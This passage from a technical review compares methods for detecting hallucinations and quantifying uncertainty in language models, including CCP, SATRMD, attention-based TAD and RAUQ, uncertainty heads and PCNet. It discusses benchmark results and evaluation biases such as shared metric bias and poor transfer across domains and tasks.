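A long answer can contain one false statement among many true ones, so a single score for the whole answer isn't always useful. The claim-level test used Mistral 7B and followed a design from *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CCP. In that design, a model writes biographies of famous people, GPT-4 splits them into short claims, and FactScore, an automatic tool, checks each claim against Wikipedia.

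CCP is the main baseline here. At each word, it takes the model's most likely alternatives and uses a small language model to compare their meanings. It divides the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning by the total probability of those that either keep or contradict it. Suppose the model is naming a person's field of study and gives "painting" a probability of .5, "art" .2, "sculpture" .2 and a year .1. If "art" keeps the meaning and "sculpture" contradicts it, CCP for the word is .7/.9, or about .78. CCP leaves out the year because it would start a different kind of claim. The uncertainty of a whole claim is 1 minus the product of these values over its words.

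This test uses ROC-AUC, the probability that a false claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a true one. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| SAPLMA | .489 |
| Maximum claim probability (MSP for one claim) | .620 |
| P(True), which asks the model if the claim is true | .638 |
| SATRMD | .647 |
| CCP | .716 |
| SATRMD+CCP | .739 |
| HUQ-SATRMD (here with CCP instead of MSP) | .750 |

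SATRMD alone is only slightly better than the simple probability and well behind CCP. Combining it with CCP through HUQ raises CCP's ROC-AUC from .716 to .750. Fadeeva and colleagues reported a margin of ±.03 for CCP with a Mistral 7B model, which is about the size of this gain. Two scores tested on the same claims should differ less by chance than that margin implies, but the experiment is still worth repeating.

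When Fadeeva and colleagues had people check 100 English claims, FactScore's automatic labels were right 77.2% of the time. Most of the uncertainty scores did slightly better against the human labels than against FactScore's, so label errors probably make all of these methods look a little worse than they are.

### Limits of the experiments

Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality and amount of its training labels. A less obvious problem is that the same quality measure can be used in both training and testing. On SamSum, for example, AlignScore is used both to select the reference answers and to grade the test answers. If AlignScore tends to underrate some kind of correct answer, the regression can learn to rate those answers as uncertain, and the test will count this as a success. MSP can't learn AlignScore's biases, so the comparison may favour the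 supervised methods. This problem doesn't affect the gains on GSM8k, where the researchers used exact matches and accuracy.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that when an uncertainty score and a quality measure share a bias, the ROC-AUC ranking of methods shifts systematically. Their main example was answer length. MSP tends to give longer answers more uncertainty, and ROUGE-L tends to give them lower scores, so the two can agree for reasons unrelated to truth, which makes MSP look better than it is. In their tests, AlignScore didn't depend on length and agreed better with human graders. They studied only question answering, so the AlignScore result is less reassuring for the summaries.

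The ROUGE-L results therefore deserve less weight. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reported that, on short factual questions with a Mistral model, perplexity had a ROC-AUC of .852 when ROUGE-L decided which answers were correct and .584 when GPT-4o mini did. The 2025 results from Shelmanov and colleagues include a similar case. On Gemma's MedQUAD answers, perplexity scored .757 with ROUGE-L and .321 with AlignScore, and SAPLMA fell from .765 to .249. SATRMD+MSP fell only from .711 to .528, so it trails both baselines under ROUGE-L but leads them under AlignScore. Human grades for a few hundred of these answers would help to settle which ranking is right.

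The PRR tables also have no margins of error, which makes small differences hard to interpret, especially on TruthfulQA with its 409 test questions. Vazhentsev and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models above 9 billion parameters. Llama and Gemma are close in size, yet on MMLU the method doubled MSP's score with one and scored slightly below MSP with the other, so there is little basis for predicting how it would do on a 70-billion-parameter model.

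## Later tests of hidden-state distance and the group's work on attention

Shelmanov's group was studying a second internal signal, attention weights, before it published the distance method. When each layer of an LLM computes a token's hidden state, it weights some earlier tokens more heavily than others. Several parallel units in each layer, called heads, produce these weights. The weights show roughly which earlier tokens influenced a new one, so they can help trace how one mistake leads to others.

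### Following an error through an answer

An LLM computes each token's probability as if everything before it were correct. In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B had to name the most widely spoken language that isn't an official language of the United States. It began with "Spanish", which was wrong, and then repeated the wording of the question. Only the first token had a low probability, so a score based on the raw token probabilities gave an uncertainty of just .06. Their method, trainable attention-based dependency (TAD), gave .75.

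They explain the missing information with a simplified model in which every token is either true or false and depends only on the one before it:

p(true) = p(true | previous true) × p(previous true) + p(true | previous false) × p(previous false)

Suppose the previous token has a .4 chance of being true, and the LLM gives the next token a probability of .95, which assumes the previous token was true. If the next token's chance of being true drops to .05 after a false token, a number the LLM doesn't supply, then its overall chance of being true is .95 × .4 + .05 × .6 = .41.

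In the first version of the paper, from August 2024, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) trained a regression to estimate this missing term from the attention between neighbouring tokens. They justified looking back only one token by noting that Gemma 7B gave its highest attention weight to the previous token in 76% of cases. The final version drops the formula, and its regression predicts each token's confidence directly. The inputs are the attention weights from all layers and heads to several earlier tokens, the probabilities of those tokens and the current one, and the confidence already estimated for the earlier tokens. The uncertainty of the whole answer is 1 minus the average confidence.

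The training target for every token is the quality of the whole answer, so TAD has the same problem as the distance method with a single false date in an otherwise decent summary. Because all tokens in an answer share the same target, a regression that received the previous token's true target as an input could simply copy it, which would be useless on new answers. The researchers therefore train two models. The first uses only token probabilities, and its predictions serve as the earlier tokens' confidence when they train the second.

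Vazhentsev and colleagues tested TAD on ten datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They report that it outperformed the existing supervised and unsupervised methods, including SATRMD, so attention did better than distance in the group's own comparison. The paper lists the baseline only as SATRMD. If this is the version without the answer's probability, TAD had an advantage, because it uses token probabilities as inputs, and adding the answer's probability to SATRMD had helped considerably in the earlier experiments.

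The group also has a version that needs no labels, called recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification (RAUQ). Panov (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models*, described it in a workshop talk. Maxim Panov is a co-author of both the distance paper and the TAD paper. In each layer, RAUQ picks the head that pays the most attention, on average, to the immediately preceding token. The first token's confidence c₁ is its probability, and for later tokens

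cᵢ = α × (probability of token i) + (1 − α) × (attention to token i − 1) × cᵢ₋₁

If α = .5, a token with a probability of .95 and an attention weight of .6 has a confidence of .745 when the previous token's confidence was .9, and .505 when it was .1. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer and takes the highest average from any layer.

Across question answering, summarization and translation with two models, RAUQ had a mean PRR of .428, compared with .350 for MSP. Perplexity reached .414 on the same tasks, so RAUQ's gain over the best low-compute baseline is small.

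### Uncertainty heads

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) replaced the regression with a small transformer, the same type of network as the LLM, called an uncertainty quantification (UQ) head. It is unrelated to the LLM's attention heads. The UQ head uses the LLM's attention weights and logits, the raw scores that the LLM turns into token probabilities, to estimate how likely each claim in an answer is to be false. It does not change what the LLM writes. In MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), Shelmanov said these heads have 10 to 20 million parameters, compared with billions in the LLMs they check. Another LLM labels the claims used to train them.

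Panov's talk included results for detectors trained only on English biographies and tested on claims about seven other subjects: cities, movies, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and events. The measure is PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged claims that are false) against recall (the share of false claims that the detector flags). Random scoring gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of claims that are false, so values can be compared within a column but not between columns.

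| Detector | Main input | Biographies | Mean of seven other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | .412 | .225 |
| CCP | Probabilities and meaning | .496 | .276 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | .536 | .352 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | .557 | .338 |
| UQ head | Attention and logits | .660 | .443 |

The UQ head was best on every subject except landmarks, where SAPLMA scored .350 and the UQ head .340.

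The UQ head also worked in languages missing from its training data. Panov reports a score of .455 in German, against .391 for the next-best method, and .556 against .479 in Chinese. In Russian it led by only .581 to .576. MBZUAI gives different margins of 13% for German, 10% for Chinese and 9% for Russian. Both sources put the UQ head ahead in all three languages, but the size of its lead in Russian is doubtful.

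### Topics and transfer

Shelmanov explained the choice of attention in the MBZUAI article in December 2025. He said that a detector built on hidden states "tends to memorize which topics it handles well" and which it handles badly, instead of learning a general notion of confidence. He called it an intuition that attention would generalize better. Panov had put the criticism more strongly in his slides a month earlier, writing that all methods based on hidden states "suffer from overfitting to a particular domain".

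This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the distance paper, which both men co-wrote and which claims strong generalization to out-of-domain data. The paper's transfer results fit Shelmanov's later view better, since the version that transferred best mostly followed the answer's probability.

A distance score could memorize topics. Hidden states reflect what a text is about, so a reference set of good answers also records which subjects the model answers well. This helps when the test questions cover the same subjects, because a medical question far from the reference set may well be of a type the model gets wrong. On a new subject, a large distance may mean only that the subject is new. Subtracting the background distance should remove some of this effect, but only for subjects that the background data covers.

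Panov's tables give less support to attention as the solution. SAPLMA, which uses hidden states, did slightly better on unfamiliar subjects than Lookback Lens, which uses only attention, and beat it on four of the seven. The UQ head beat both, but it also uses logits and has a more powerful design, so these results don't show that attention alone explains its lead.

A change of task did far more damage than a change of subject. Panov showed detectors trained on question answering and tested on two summarization datasets and one translation dataset:

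| Method | Main input | Mean PRR |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | .342 |
| MIND | Hidden states | .099 |
| TAD | Attention and probabilities | .091 |
| Sheeps | Hidden states | .080 |
| Factoscope | Hidden states | .077 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | −.013 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | −.061 |

All the trained detectors did much worse than MSP. TAD's inputs include token probabilities, but these helped it little on the new tasks. Supervised detectors seem prone to overfitting to a task, whichever internal signal they use. Panov's closing flowchart still lists TAD and UQ heads as the recommended methods for people with labelled data and access to the model's internals, but it doesn't include SATRMD.

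Outside the group, the evidence on hidden states is mixed. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, transferred well between most domains but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies told in situations that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. Training on all the domains together restored strong performance. This suggests that a distance method might also transfer better with a more varied reference set, although a probe learns a direction that separates true from false, while MD measures distance from a centre in every direction.

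### Are hallucinations unusual?

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, raised a more basic objection to distance. They compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, using Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and 13B. In one task, RAGTruth, the model must stick to a given document, and human annotators marked every unsupported passage. The other three test short factual answers, long factual answers, and whether the model declines to describe something that doesn't exist.

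Four tasks and three models make 12 settings. MD and RMD were each among the five worst scores in 10 of them, and RDE in 7. Since each task has three settings, MD and RMD must each have been near the bottom on every task with at least one model. CCP and CoCoA, both of which Shelmanov co-developed, offered the best compromise between average performance and consistency. (CoCoA multiplies a probability score by the disagreement between sampled answers.)

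No score was reliable in every setting. When the model stayed the same but the task changed, the rankings of the scores had an agreement of only .09 to .13, where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation. On RAGTruth with the 13B Llama, the token count of a response alone had a ROC-AUC of .75, higher than any uncertainty score.

Agnimo and colleagues suggest, as a plausible interpretation, that density scores do badly because they measure how typical a response is. The same model produces hallucinated and correct answers by the same process, so there's no reason for a hallucinated answer's hidden states to be unusual. Agnimo and colleagues add that the choice of layer, training data and background text may also matter.

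The 2025 method can be defended fairly well. Agnimo and colleagues ran LM-Polygraph's estimators unmodified, and the library's standard MD represents each answer by one vector. The 2025 method scores individual tokens and compares them only with tokens from good answers, so a response can be typical of the model and still be far from the reference set. The three HalluLens tasks (every task except RAGTruth) also had only 1,000 training examples each, so with one vector per answer, the covariance matrix has the same gaps as in the LM-Polygraph benchmark. The study confirms on new tasks that the older scores work badly, but it didn't test SATRMD.

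The reply only partly answers the objection. Selecting good answers helps only if wrong answers look different from them, and averaging over tokens can hide that difference. RAGTruth responses average about 194 tokens, and a response counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage. If five tokens in a response of that length have twice the normal distance and the rest are normal, the average rises by less than 3%. A claim-level score would reduce this problem because it would average over fewer tokens.

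### Recall and truth

A model's internal states may be almost the same for some wrong answers as for correct ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might answer "Chicago" because it strongly associates Obama with Chicago. For an obscure person, it may have no useful association and just name a plausible city.

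The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking the model's attention to the person or thing in the prompt and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

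On Llama, existing detectors caught unassociated hallucinations well, with ROC-AUCs of about .86 to .93. For associated hallucinations, the range was .48 to .69, so some detectors were no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling learned information, rather than whether the answer is true.

An overall score can hide this weakness. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors, so a detector with a ROC-AUC of .6 on those and .9 on the rest would still score .85 overall (.16 × .6 + .84 × .9). The problem is probably worse in ordinary use, because people ask about well-known subjects. For the most popular subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so nearly three in ten errors were associated.

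The labelling rule exaggerates the similarity somewhat, because it counts an error as an associated hallucination only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the similar attention patterns unsurprising. But they also corrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, and both corruptions affected correct answers and associated hallucinations similarly.

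Their results suggest what Mahalanobis distance would catch, though they didn't measure it. Answers about obscure subjects should lie far from the good answers, while confident misconceptions should lie close to them. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions about misconceptions, SATRMD without the probability did slightly worse than MSP on Llama, which fits this pattern. Attention may not solve the problem either, because confident misconceptions and good answers also share attention patterns. Training a model to decline such questions had the same difficulty, with refusal rates of 82% for unassociated hallucinations and only 33% for associated ones.

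### Learning from wrong answers

The distance method uses wrong answers only in its final regression, after it has fitted the means and covariances. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) uses them in the density model itself. Its detector, PCNet, takes the last token's hidden state from the final layer, compresses it with a small neural network, and computes its density with a probabilistic circuit, a network that combines simple distributions by adding and multiplying them. The sums let the circuit represent several clusters, which a single Gaussian can't do, and some of the simple distributions have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

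PCNet trains on pairs of hidden states, one factual and one hallucinated, and minimizes

α × [−log density(factual)] + (1 − α) × max(0, γ + log density(hallucinated) − log density(factual))

The first part raises the density of factual states. The second adds a penalty unless the factual state's log density exceeds the hallucinated state's by at least γ. For example, if γ = 2 and the log densities are −3 for the factual state and −4 for the hallucinated one, the gap is 1, which is 1 less than γ, so the penalty is 1.

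Nielsen and colleagues tested PCNet on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and reached ROC-AUCs of up to .99, with near-perfect detection on CoQA and on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. These results are striking for a density score, and they answer part of the typicality objection. The compression network can learn to move hallucinated states away from factual ones even when the hallucinated states are not unusual in the original space.

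But that makes PCNet partly a classifier, so it may overfit to its training domain as other supervised detectors do. The four baselines were token probability, a probe that predicts semantic entropy, a detector trained on unlabelled answers, and a model that checks answers against the source passage. None of them was trained on the factual and hallucinated labels that PCNet uses. A comparison with SAPLMA or SATRMD, trained on the same pairs, would show how much of the improvement comes from the density model rather than the labels.
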